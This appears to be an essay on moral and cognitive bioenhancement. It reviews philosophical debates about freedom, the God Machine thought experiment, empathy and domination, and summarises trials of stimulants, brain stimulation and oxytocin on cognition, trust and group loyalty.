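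Persson and Savulescu also argue that moral education works too slowly, because people have improved little since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates compared with the progress of technology. But they quote an estimate by the psychologist Steven Pinker that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had killed the same share of the population as wars in a typical tribal society. By this estimate, the death rate from war had fallen by 95% without any biomedical enhancement. Persson and Savulescu answer that a single outbreak of violence could now destroy all life on Earth. If so, the case for urgency rests more on the power of modern weapons than on how little people have improved.

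### The freedom to fall

Harris's best-known objection is that moral enhancement would take away the "freedom to fall", a phrase he adapts from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*. He argues that people make choices in the space between knowing what is good and doing it. If they could not choose badly, choosing well would be no achievement, and they would lose both their freedom and their virtue.

Persson and Savulescu reply that this objection misunderstands what moral enhancement would do. A thoroughly decent person finds it psychologically impossible to commit certain crimes, but nobody regards her as a robot or less free than a person who is sometimes tempted. An enhanced person would refrain for the same reasons. They also argue, and Harris agrees, that if women are on average more altruistic than men, this doesn't make them less free.

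They add an argument meant to work whatever the truth about free will. If people can be free even though earlier causes determine everything they do, then a drug that causes someone to do what he believes to be right more often doesn't make him less free. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, then no drug can fully determine those choices either, and their freedom limits the drug's effect.

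This works well for a drug that moderately strengthens good motives. It is harder to reconcile with the original purpose of moral enhancement, which was to stop even the rare person who wants to kill millions. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, accuses Persson and Savulescu of retreating from their 2008 position that enhancement should be compulsory and should "ensure" that nobody would use weapons of mass destruction. They later wrote mostly about improving motivation. The difficulty is real, because an enhancement mild enough to leave people free to do terrible things may not stop the few who are determined to do them, while one strong enough to stop those few looks more like the loss of freedom that Harris fears.

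### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson explored the stronger kind of intervention through a thought experiment in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012). The God Machine is a supercomputer that monitors everyone's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It doesn't intervene in petty theft or tax evasion, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and only preventing something worse can justify it. Savulescu and Persson don't expect anyone to build such a machine soon, if ever, and they don't call it moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve people's motives. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* makes a similar point about Douglas's definition, noting that someone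 who can no longer act on immoral motives may still have them.

They argue that the machine would take away less freedom than it seems to. Borrowing an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, they imagine a mechanism in your brain that would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. If you decide rightly for your own reasons, the mechanism never operates. You could not have done otherwise, yet you seem to deserve as much praise as anyone else. Similarly, someone who stays in a room because he likes it there seems to stay freely, even if the door is locked and he doesn't know it.

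Harris disagrees. If the government secretly cancels your passport, you have lost something, even if you never try to travel and so never find out. Or suppose a dying patient saves up painkillers in case life becomes unbearable, and someone secretly replaces them. The patient dies without needing them, but for months wrongly believed they had a choice.

Both sides can be right, because they are partly discussing different things. Frankfurt's example is about whether someone deserves praise or blame for what they did, while Harris's examples are about what people are able to do. A person can act freely on a particular occasion and still lack an option that he would value. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, argues that praise is a problem as well, because people in this imaginary world know that the machine exists and so seem unable to take credit for not murdering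 anyone.

The remaining question is how much it matters if people lose the option to commit serious wrongs. Harris objects that people could no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, and quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why anyone should learn about good and evil if a child must be tortured for it. They have the stronger case, because few people would put a murderer's freedom to kill above the victim's life, and the police already try to stop murders before they happen.

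### Domination

The philosopher Robert Sparrow is more worried about who controls the God Machine. His paper *Better Living Through Chemistry* relies on Philip Pettit's theory that freedom means not being under anyone else's power. Pettit imagines a slave whose kind master never interferes with anything he does. The slave still isn't free, because the master could change his mind at any moment. The God Machine holds the same kind of power over everybody. It blocks only the worst crimes, but the same technique could control any other decision. Sparrow concludes that it would take away everyone's freedom altogether, even that of people who never think of committing a crime.

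Sparrow also draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to explain why moral education differs from drugs that one person imposes on another. A teacher uses language and must in principle be ready to justify what she teaches, so her pupil can disagree and may even change the teacher's mind. Someone who uses a drug to alter another person's brain treats that person as an object, and needs to know only whether the treatment works. This difference would remain even if both methods changed the brain in the same way. Sparrow somewhat idealises education here, because small children learn much of their morality from rewards, punishments and imitation, although they do grow up and argue with their parents.

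Self-enhancement largely avoids this problem. In *Reply to Commentaries*, Savulescu, Douglas and Persson suggest that moral enhancement is most likely to preserve autonomy when a person freely chooses it and it weakens a desire that was restricting their autonomy. An example would be a man who takes a drug to control a temper he hates. Sparrow accepts that such cases can respect autonomy and even increase it.

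Persson and Savulescu propose that an elected assembly regularly review the God Machine and decide borderline cases. This would help, because people are less at the mercy of a power they jointly control. However, some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would be permanently forbidden, and others permanently permitted. If members of the assembly were about to change the status of one of these acts, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu defend this by noting that democracies make mistakes and that Hitler came to power through elections. But whoever wrote the permanent rules would have power over every later generation, and no vote could correct an error in them.

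Harris adds that a machine able to make such judgements would have to think for itself, and might reach conclusions its makers never intended. It might decide that sight leads people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born blind. Persson and Savulescu admit that the machine could malfunction. They reply that billions of people trust the Christian God although he permits the torture of children, but this comparison doesn't make the machine any less dangerous.

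### Whether more empathy is better

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in his book *Against Empathy* that empathy is a poor guide to what is right, even though increasing it looks like an obvious way to make people kinder. By empathy he means feeling what you believe someone else feels. He compares it to a spotlight that picks out people who are nearby, familiar and similar to us. He also calls it "innumerate", since nobody can empathise with more than one or two people at a time, so a single child in a photograph may move us more than a million malaria victims. He adds that empathy for our own side's victims can drive us to war and atrocity.

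*The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) discusses an experiment that the philosopher Jesse Prinz uses to make a similar case. Volunteers read about a woman waiting for medical treatment and overwhelmingly chose to move her up the list, ahead of anonymous patients who needed the treatment more. Volunteers who felt less for her might well have left the list alone, which would have been fairer. Empathy could similarly bias a judge who has met only one of the two families in a dispute, or an official dividing a budget between a village she has visited and ten she hasn't.

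Persson and Savulescu accept most of these criticisms of empathy but think it would be a mistake to do without it. They take empathising to mean imagining another person's feelings rather than sharing them, and people can do this deliberately. If you learn you will be in severe pain this afternoon, you imagine it at once and look for a way to avoid it. Pain you expect next year hardly moves you, but you can reason that it will be just as real and make yourself imagine it. You can do the same for a stranger whose appearance puts you off. For a large group, you can imagine one member's suffering and remind yourself that everyone else's is as real.

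Bloom would rather rely on compassion and concern, which he thinks don't require empathy. Persson and Savulescu object that compassion and concern have the same biases as empathy, probably because empathy is their source. People also need a motive to act, and understanding what others feel isn't enough, since con men and torturers understand it well. Peterson, in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others*, likewise treats empathy as a virtue that people can cultivate, but admits that it sometimes makes them unfair.

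Reflective empathy is an attractive ideal, but the correction comes from the reflection. The volunteers who moved the woman up the list could have imagined the patients she would displace, but only if they had first remembered that those patients existed and needed the treatment more. A drug that strengthened all their empathy equally might not have helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man gives his neighbour's suffering a weight of 10, a stranger's equal suffering 1, and his own inconvenience 3. He will help the neighbour but not the stranger. If a drug makes his empathy four times stronger, the weights for the neighbour and the stranger become 40 and 4, and he will now help the stranger too. But when he has to choose between them, he still gives the neighbour's suffering ten times as much weight.

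More empathy can make people less selfish without making them less partial. This matters for large-scale harm because people often fight wars out of loyalty to their own group. Persson and Savulescu quote the primatologist Frans de Waal's view that hostility towards outsiders strengthened solidarity within groups, and that morality emerged from this solidarity. An enhancement that strengthened group loyalty could make people safer from their neighbours while putting foreigners at greater risk.

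### Disagreement about what is moral

People who disagree about morality will also disagree about which drugs improve it. In one experiment, volunteers who took citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin levels in the brain, became less likely to approve of killing one person to save several. Harris and his colleague Sarah Chan called serotonin a moral "de-enhancer" because they thought it made emotion override reasoning. Someone who believes it is always wrong to kill an innocent person could call the same change an improvement. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, quoted by Specker and colleagues, warned that people may never agree that a drug enhances morality unless they agree on which mental processes matter to it.

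Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, think Harris and Chan's objection backfires. If raising serotonin makes moral judgement worse, then lowering it might make it better, and that too would be a biomedical enhancement. Leaving serotonin at its natural level doesn't avoid the issue, because there is no single natural level. Serotonin levels vary from person to person, partly for genetic reasons, and they also change over the day and with diet. Domesticated chickpeas contain more tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin, than wild ones, and some researchers think ancient farmers selected them for their effects on people. Millions of people already take citalopram and similar drugs for depression, and these drugs may also be changing their moral judgement.

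Kahane and Savulescu extend Bostrom and Ord's reversal test to such traits, and think it unlikely that the present level is the best one. The world may need a mixture of gentle and aggressive people, but they doubt the present mixture is ideal, since about 1% of people are psychopaths. Their argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks biology should never influence moral judgement, because it already does. But it doesn't show which way to change the level, and the participants in this debate disagree about whether more serotonin makes people better or worse.

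Defenders of moral enhancement can look for an overlapping consensus, the political philosopher John Rawls's term for conclusions that people with different but reasonable outlooks all accept for their own reasons. Socialists and libertarians disagree about taxes, but both condemn sadism, delight in cheating and violent impulsiveness. Schools and criminal courts already work roughly this way. The law, for example, punishes murder and theft but not a failure to give to charity. A state could support only treatments for such agreed defects and let adults choose more controversial changes for themselves.

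This may be enough for violent crime, but many global problems persist because reasonable people disagree. A commenter on Andersson's blog post *Moral Enhancement Won't Work* gave climate change as an example. The commenter suggested that Indians tend to see it as a matter of justice after colonialism and Americans as a pollution problem, so making both more morally sensitive might only deepen the disagreement.

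### Who would design the programme

Andersson, who wrote the post as a philosophy student in Gothenburg, argues that Persson and Savulescu's plan for moral enhancement defeats itself. They say that people's moral psychology is not good enough for the problems they face, but any institution that designed the programme would consist of the same people, and their faults would influence its rules. The designers couldn't enhance themselves first, because someone would have to decide how. Andersson concludes that if people are good enough to run the programme well, they don't need it.

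Another reader, Owen Schaefer, replied that the same reasoning would rule out moral education, since parents and teachers have faults too. Schaefer also thought Andersson had exaggerated the premise. Persson and Savulescu need only say that people sometimes fail and that some failures could be catastrophic, not that people are bad. People whose judgement is usually reliable can design safeguards against their own lapses, as they do when they make laws. Similarly, a smoker can throw away her cigarettes in the morning because she knows she'll want one at night.

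Schaefer is right that flawed people can improve themselves, but mistakes are easier to discover and correct in education than in biomedical enhancement. Millions of parents and teachers teach somewhat different things, and their pupils can reject what they hear. A worldwide enhancement programme would give everyone the same treatment, and if it changed their standards of right and wrong, they might not recognise a mistake. Small, reversible trials with volunteers would avoid much of this danger, but would do little about the urgent threats that concern Persson and Savulescu.

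### Voluntary, compulsory or covert

The strongest argument for compulsory moral enhancement is that the most dangerous people have the least reason to volunteer. Vojin Rakić accepts that people don't always do what they believe is right, but argues that moral enhancement should be voluntary because survival does not justify every loss of freedom. Parker Crutchfield argues that if moral enhancement should be compulsory, it should also be secret. He sees it as a public health matter and thinks a secret programme would respect people's liberty and autonomy better than open coercion.

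On Sparrow's account of freedom, a secret programme would be worse than open compulsion, even though it would not have to force anyone into a clinic, because people cannot contest a power they don't know about. It would also be hard to run safely. Doctors find many rare side effects of a drug after its release because patients who know what they are taking report their symptoms. If nobody knew about the treatment, a harmful effect on millions of people could go unexplained for years.

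Social pressure might lead many people to accept moral enhancement without compulsion. One reader who responded to Andersson imagined a treatment that gave people an advantage when applying for jobs as police officers, doctors or teachers. Banks would prefer enhanced employees because they would commit less fraud. As more people took the treatment, refusing it would look suspicious, and even those who thought themselves moral enough would want the certificate. Enhanced people would also vote, shop and raise children, so society might benefit even if not everyone took part. Another reader objected that employers would pay for loyalty rather than goodness, and that a government might want officials who shared its ideology. The scheme also wouldn't reach someone planning an attack alone who had no interest in a respectable job.

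### Obedience

Sparrow expects governments to find it much easier to make people docile than to make them act for the right reasons. Courage can serve a good cause or a bad one, and a drug that makes people loving may lead them to favour those close to them over distant strangers with a stronger claim. A drug is unlikely to make people love only what deserves it. But a ruler who wants obedience needs only a less precise drug, one that dulls anger and makes people less inclined to protest.

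A science of moral enhancement could also justify inequality. If tests seemed to show that some citizens were more moral than others, someone would soon propose giving those citizens more votes. Dictators already say that only they can protect the nation, and Sparrow expects them to claim that science has proved they are morally superior. Since people disagree about what morality is, a fraudulent test would be hard to expose.

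Persson and Savulescu accept that people could misuse moral enhancement, as they can misuse other technologies. Sparrow thinks it would be too dangerous unless citizens were educated and respected each other's rights, and that a society with such citizens probably wouldn't need it. The second claim is too hasty, because a well-governed country may be able to prevent its government from abusing a moral enhancement drug and still be unable to stop one person with an engineered virus. But moral enhancement would probably not reach that person unless it were compulsory, and a government with the power to treat everyone could also use the treatment to remove opposition. If that left nobody willing to resist, the regime might last indefinitely, which could itself be an existential catastrophe.

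## Trials of drugs and devices meant to sharpen healthy minds

Persson and Savulescu fear that cleverer people could more easily cause a catastrophe, while Fenton hopes that cleverer scientists would prevent one. Both views assume that something can make healthy people considerably cleverer. The drugs people most often try for this are the stimulants methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil. Doctors prescribe the first two mainly for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil mainly for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine raise the brain's levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemical messengers involved in motivation and alertness. Modafinil also affects dopamine, but pharmacologists do not fully understand how it works.

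Many healthy people already take drugs to think better. *Beyond attention* (Kappes, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) cites a global survey in which 14% of respondents had done so in the past year, up from 5% in 2015.

### More effort, worse moves

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested all three stimulants on "knapsack problems". For each problem, participants saw 10 or 12 items on a screen, each with a weight and a value, and had up to four minutes to choose the most valuable set within a weight limit. Twelve items allow 4,096 combinations, too many to try one by one, so a solver needs a system. Many everyday tasks, such as planning a delivery route, are difficult in the same way, but the usual laboratory tests of attention and memory don't capture this difficulty.

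A tiny invented example shows what the researchers measured. The limit is 10 kg.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | 66 | 11 |
| B | 5 kg | 50 | 10 |
| C | 5 kg | 50 | 10 |
| D | 3 kg | 15 | 5 |

The best answer is B and C, worth 100. The obvious method is to start with the item that has the most value per kilogram, which is A. Only D fits after that, for a total of 81.

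Suppose Ann studies the list and packs B and C. She reaches 100 in two moves, a gain of 50 per move. Ben packs A and D, takes both out and then packs B and C. He also reaches 100, but in six moves, a gain of about 17 per move. Cal packs A and D, swaps A for B and then swaps them back. He submits 81 after six moves, a gain of 13.5 per move. Bowman and colleagues define the quality of effort as this average gain per move, as a share of the best possible value.

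The trial had 40 healthy participants aged 18 to 35. Each came in four times, at least a week apart, and took a different capsule each time, containing 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. The drug doses were high by clinical standards. The order was random, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which capsule was being taken. At each visit the participants attempted eight problems twice.

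The drugs made people work harder. Compared with placebo, people on methylphenidate spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and made 6 more moves. On dextroamphetamine, they spent 19 seconds longer and made 7 more moves. On modafinil, the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. People on methylphenidate spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with placebo.

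Despite the extra work, the drugs did not significantly change how often people found the best solution, which was about half the time. The average value of their knapsacks fell slightly but significantly. The quality of effort fell on all three drugs, by about as much as if the problems had become 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. People's first full knapsacks also had fewer items in common with the best one, which suggests that they were packing more haphazardly.

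People whose quality of effort was above average on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and vice versa. The correlation between placebo and drug scores was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. Luck alone would pull high scorers back towards the average but not past it, so this looks like a real effect. One reason for caution is that people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, although the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways. The trial also had only 40 participants, so the reversal needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

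### Small gains on simpler tests

The drugs do somewhat better on ordinary laboratory tests. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 47 studies of adults who were not sleep-deprived. The table gives each drug's average effect compared with placebo and the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The last column converts the average to IQ points, on the generous assumption that the effect carries over fully to IQ.

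| Drug | Studies | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | about 2 |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | about 3 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | about 3 |

Strong enhancement would need an effect of at least 2, about ten times the largest of these. The true averages may be even lower, because 22 published papers lacked usable figures and many of them found no effect. Roberts and colleagues conclude that dextroamphetamine doesn't improve cognition at all. That conclusion is too strong, because their estimate for it is the same as for methylphenidate, only less certain.

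The benefits also varied by drug and task. Methylphenidate helped people recall what they had learned (effect size 0.43), keep their attention on a task (0.42) and hold back hasty responses (0.27), but it did not help them switch between tasks. Modafinil helped only with updating, or replacing old information in working memory with new (0.28). An earlier review, *Pills or Push-Ups?*, cites a far larger effect for methylphenidate (1.4) from an older meta-analysis, but still concludes that such drugs work no better than computer training, exercise or sleep.

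The tasks above don't test reasoning, which is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, tested reasoning in 48 men, who took methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine on one day and placebo on another. The men had to pick the shape that completed a pattern, as in many IQ tests, and none of the drugs made a significant difference. Scores rose a little on methylphenidate and fell a little on the other two, but with 16 men per drug these changes could easily be chance. Methylphenidate did help with memory. A day after seeing a list of 72 words, the men recalled about 21, compared with 14 on placebo. Caffeine shortened reaction times by about 13 milliseconds, and modafinil had no significant effect on anything measured.

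The best evidence for modafinil comes from Müller, Rowe and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking*. They gave 200 mg of the drug to 32 rested volunteers and a placebo to another 32. The modafinil group needed fewer attempts to solve planning puzzles, especially the hardest ones, and made fewer errors on a difficult test of working memory. They also enjoyed the tests much more. Their creativity did not improve, and they scored lower on one measure of it, the flexibility of their ideas. The researchers used one-sided statistical tests, which make it easier to find an improvement. Bowman and colleagues found no benefit from the same dose on difficult problems, so the result seems to depend heavily on the kind of problem.

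*Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) reports a trial in which 75 students spent 35 minutes studying four short texts, on subjects such as Viking settlements, and took an exam on them the next day. Some took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, some took it before the exam, and the rest took only a placebo. The placebo group averaged 37.8 out of 72 points, compared with 39.4 for those who took the drug before studying and 40.9 for those who took it before the exam.

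These differences were not statistically significant, but the paper's title overstates what its data show. The larger difference is an effect of about 0.36, which is above the average in the meta-analysis. A trial with about 25 people per group cannot distinguish a small benefit from none. It would need almost 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

### Chess against the clock

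Chess is a good test of complex thinking because the result of a game is easy to measure. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017), Andreas Franke and colleagues gave 39 male players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine and placebo on different days. Each day the men played 20 fifteen-minute games against a computer program set to their own strength.

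Over all 3,059 games, the three drugs did not improve players' results. All three made players think longer about their moves, so they ran out of time more often. Modafinil and methylphenidate raised scores only when the researchers left out the 183 games lost on time or adjusted for game length. ECNP's press release, *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), put the benefit at about a 5% better chance of winning each game, the same as always playing white.

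Excluding games lost on time makes the drugs look better than they were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player scores 50 points in 100 games both on placebo and on a drug, but loses 3 games on time with placebo and 7 with the drug. Excluding those losses raises his score to 51.5% on placebo (50 of 97) and 53.8% on the drug (50 of 93). The drug then seems to improve his score by more than two percentage points, although he scored the same on both. Adjusting for game length has a similar weakness, because the drugs made the games longer.

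The drugs might still help someone who has plenty of time. Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, suspect that the drugs only restrained the chess players' impulse to move too quickly, without deepening their thinking. The players were amateurs, and professionals have already learned not to rush. Patience could be an advantage in scientific work, much of which has no strict time limit, but Bowman and colleagues' participants also rarely ran out of time, and their extra effort gained them nothing.

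### Who gains, and who only feels sharper

Brain scans may explain why people on stimulants try harder but improve little. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, analysed scans of 5,795 children, 337 of whom had taken a stimulant that morning. The scans show which brain regions tend to be active at the same time. The children on stimulants differed from the rest in regions connected with wakefulness and reward, but not in the networks that direct attention, and the pattern resembled that of children who slept longer. Five healthy adults showed similar changes after taking methylphenidate. If this is right, stimulants make people more awake and make a dull task seem more worthwhile, which would keep someone working on a knapsack problem without giving them a better way to solve it.

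Kay and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who initially performed poorly improved most on stimulants, while strong performers didn't improve or even got worse, but believed they had done better. This matters for safety because a small average gain can have a large effect at the top of the range. If a drug added 3 IQ points to everyone, the share of people above 145 would rise from about one in 740 to one in 390. This would almost double the number of exceptionally able people among both potential attackers and defenders. But if the strongest performers gain nothing, their number won't rise.

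Stimulants have a clearer benefit for people who are short of sleep, and several air forces, including the American and Dutch ones, allow pilots to use modafinil on some missions. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025) kept 11 Belgian student pilots awake through the night, once on modafinil and once on placebo. The pilots reacted faster on modafinil at 2 and 4 in the morning. Their ratings of their own performance corresponded somewhat with their reaction times on placebo, but not on modafinil.

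Van Cutsem and colleagues see this as a sign of overconfidence, which earlier researchers had found in the first hours after a dose. But modafinil may simply have kept the pilots' reactions steady, leaving less variation for them to notice. Overconfidence would be a serious drawback, because tired pilots, surgeons and people guarding dangerous material need to know when they are slow so that they can hand over to someone else. Feeling better is also poor evidence of thinking better. Batistela, Bueno and colleagues (2016), in *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, tested three doses on 36 people and found no improvement on any test, but those who took the highest dose reported greater wellbeing.

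The side effects in these trials were mostly mild. Repantis and colleagues recorded four complaints after methylphenidate (including insomnia and restlessness), two cases of insomnia after modafinil, and four complaints after caffeine. But researchers usually exclude anyone with a heart condition or a history of mental illness, and people who buy pills from a friend aren't screened. Roberts and colleagues warn that methylphenidate has a high potential for abuse and that an overdose can cause hallucinations and seizures. Modafinil carries less risk of abuse and is less dangerous in an overdose.

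### Electric currents and implants

Brain stimulation could in principle avoid some of the drawbacks of drugs, because it can target part of the brain. The simplest method, transcranial direct current stimulation, passes a weak current between two electrodes on the head, making nerve cells slightly more or less likely to fire. Mihailov and Savulescu cite a meta-analysis which found that stimulating the left prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, during working memory training gave healthy people a small but significant benefit. Some computer gamers already use such devices, and chess authorities don't forbid them.

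A small benefit from electrical stimulation combined with training is much less than a rise in general intelligence. People who practise a memory exercise get better at that exercise, and a current that speeds up this learning may not help them with an unfamiliar problem. A fair test would measure reasoning on tasks that no participant had practised, and measure it again months later.

Implants are even further from enhancing healthy people. If NEO and Neuralink's device succeed, paralysed patients will regain some of what healthy people can already do with their hands. Even an implant that let a healthy person write faster than she can type would help her express her thoughts faster without improving them.

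An enhancement implant would have to improve memory or reasoning itself, and showing that it did would require operating on healthy volunteers. A paralysed patient may reasonably risk bleeding or infection for the chance to pick up a cup. A healthy volunteer has much less to gain, so such trials will be hard to justify until implants have a long record of safety in patients.

### From one dose in a laboratory to years of use

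Roberts and colleagues could combine only the results of single doses, but students may take stimulants for weeks before an exam, and some professionals may take them for years. Over that time, the benefit might fade as the body adapts, or people might come to need the drug just to perform normally. Most participants were healthy people in their twenties, many of them at university, so the trials provide little evidence about older people or about the experienced scientists whose work could matter most for humanity's safety.

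The choice of test is another weakness. Bowman and colleagues also gave their participants a standard set of computer tests of memory, planning and reaction time. Neither the participants' scores on these tests nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how the drugs would affect the same people on knapsack problems. A short test that cannot predict performance on another laboratory task an hour later is unlikely to predict what someone will discover over a career.

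Hardly any of these trials measured how people on the drugs treat others. Kappes and colleagues came closest. They gave 151 adults methylphenidate, atomoxetine (another ADHD drug) or a placebo, and asked them to roll a die 25 times in private and report the results. Half of the numbers won £1 each, so honest people would report winning about 50% of the time. The placebo group reported 61%, which implies they passed off about 22% of their losing rolls as wins. The methylphenidate group reported 53.7%, which implies about 7%. The atomoxetine group reported 56.7%, which did not differ significantly from either other group.

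This surprising result suggests that a drug people take to concentrate might also make them more honest. But each lie was worth a pound, and the money came only from the research budget. A person who reports dice rolls honestly might still be willing to hurt someone. Methylphenidate also had no significant effect on how much of £20 participants gave to charities such as the Red Cross.

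## Experiments that change empathy, trust and moral judgement

Other drugs act more directly than methylphenidate on how people treat each other. The most studied is oxytocin, a hormone the body makes during childbirth, breastfeeding and bonding. Volunteers in experiments take it as a nasal spray.

### Oxytocin and the trust game

Interest in oxytocin grew after *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues, 2005), which tested its effect on male students in Zurich using a trust game. Two strangers each start with 12 units of money, worth 4.80 Swiss francs. One of them, the investor, can send 0, 4, 8 or 12 units to the other, the trustee, and the experimenter triples whatever he sends. The trustee then chooses how much to return, and the two never play each other again.

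If the investor sends all 12 units, the trustee has 48 units, or 19.20 francs. If the trustee returns half, each gets 9.60 francs, twice what they started with. If he returns nothing, he keeps the 19.20 francs and the investor gets nothing.

The 29 investors who took oxytocin sent an average of 9.6 units, about 17% more than the 29 who took a placebo. Thirteen of the oxytocin group sent everything each time, compared with six of the placebo group. When a random mechanism decided how much came back, investors sent an average of 7.5 units with or without oxytocin, so the drug didn't simply make people more willing to take risks.

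Trustees on oxytocin, however, returned no more than trustees on placebo, so the drug made people more trusting without making them more trustworthy. The investors who took it didn't expect better returns, and those who sent the full 12 units earned slightly less on average than those who sent fewer. Trustees got most of the benefit of this extra trust. *Trust Games and Beyond* describes a later experiment in which investors learned that trustees had betrayed them about half the time. Those on placebo then sent less, but those on oxytocin sent as much as before. This would be dangerous in an arms inspector, or in anyone else who has to notice when a partner is cheating.

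The evidence from 2005 was also fairly weak. Kosfeld and colleagues used a one-sided test, which gave a probability of 2.9% that chance alone would produce such a difference. The more usual two-sided test gives about 6%, just above the conventional limit of 5%. According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a critical review, six studies had failed to replicate the finding by 2015. Another early study used a different test of trust, in which volunteers put confidential information about themselves in an envelope and chose how securely to close it. It reported that oxytocin had a very large effect on their choice. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment twice and ruled out a large effect, though not a small one.

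Ernst Fehr, the senior researcher on the 2005 study, later helped run a much larger replication, published in 2020. The team registered its hypothesis and statistical tests in advance so that nobody could choose them to fit the data. In *Oxytocin and Trust*, Declerck, Boone and colleagues report testing 677 men in Germany and Belgium. Some of the men first sat at a table with seven others, as in the original experiment, and the rest never met. The researchers expected oxytocin to work best after this brief contact, but it had no effect in that group. Among the men who never met, it seemed to increase trust only in those who had scored low on a questionnaire about trusting others. The team had not predicted this result and warned readers to treat it with caution.

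In *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2026) later tested the hormone on 359 distrustful men, who played a trust game anonymously. Those on oxytocin sent about 15% more money. When the researchers added 219 distrustful men from an earlier sample, the increase was 16.9%. In the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, Fehr suggests that the hormone may make people expect more cooperation or reduce their fear of being cheated. The second explanation fits the 2005 experiment better, because oxytocin didn't change investors' expectations in it.

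In *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, Kroll, Schruers and colleagues found no effect among 211 people, nor in a pooled sample of 532 that included data from the 2020 replication. They concluded that any general effect is too small for most laboratories to study. They also found no sign that the effect depends on how trusting people are initially, which conflicts with Vogt and colleagues' result. Vogt and colleagues' trial is the better test of distrustful men because it recruited only them. But the most distrustful men in it responded no more strongly than the mildly distrustful ones, which is odd if the drug affects only distrustful people. An independent team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on its result.

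### Loyalty to one's own side

Oxytocin might also make people kinder only to their own group. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues, in *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), ran five placebo-controlled experiments with men. Two used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and names or faces into categories. Someone who associates his own group with pleasant things sorts faster when the two share a key. Another experiment measured how readily the men attributed complex human emotions to each group. In the last two, the men chose whether to sacrifice one person, from their own group or another, to save several others.

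In experiments on men by De Dreu and colleagues, oxytocin increased favouritism towards the men's own group and, to a lesser extent, hostility to outsiders. The researchers suggested that oxytocin plays a part in conflict and violence between groups. Critics soon replied that the experiments were clever but the data didn't clearly support the claim that oxytocin promotes ethnocentrism.

Later evidence mostly supports the claim that oxytocin increases favouritism, but not the claim that it increases hostility. *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology of parochial altruism* describes three experiments in which oxytocin increased trust within the group without increasing hatred or distrust of rivals. *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* likewise concludes that oxytocin makes people like their own group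 more but doesn't change their opinion of outsiders.

Oxytocin can also improve relations with outsiders. In *The effects of intranasal oxytocin on black participants' responses to outgroup acceptance and rejection*, participants on oxytocin liked members of another group more, and cooperated more with them, after getting positive feedback from them. The researchers think oxytocin makes people more sensitive to social signals, so its effect depends on whether the signals are friendly. De Dreu's volunteers faced competition between groups, which may explain the different results.

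Most threats to humanity's safety involve competition, so the experiments on conflict deserve more weight here. *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members* (De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues, 2012) found that men given oxytocin became less cooperative towards a rival group when weaker members of their own group had the most to lose. In *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans* (Zhang, Gross and colleagues, 2019), 480 men played a game in which one group spent money to attack and another spent money to defend itself. Attackers given oxytocin spent less on attacks but coordinated them better.

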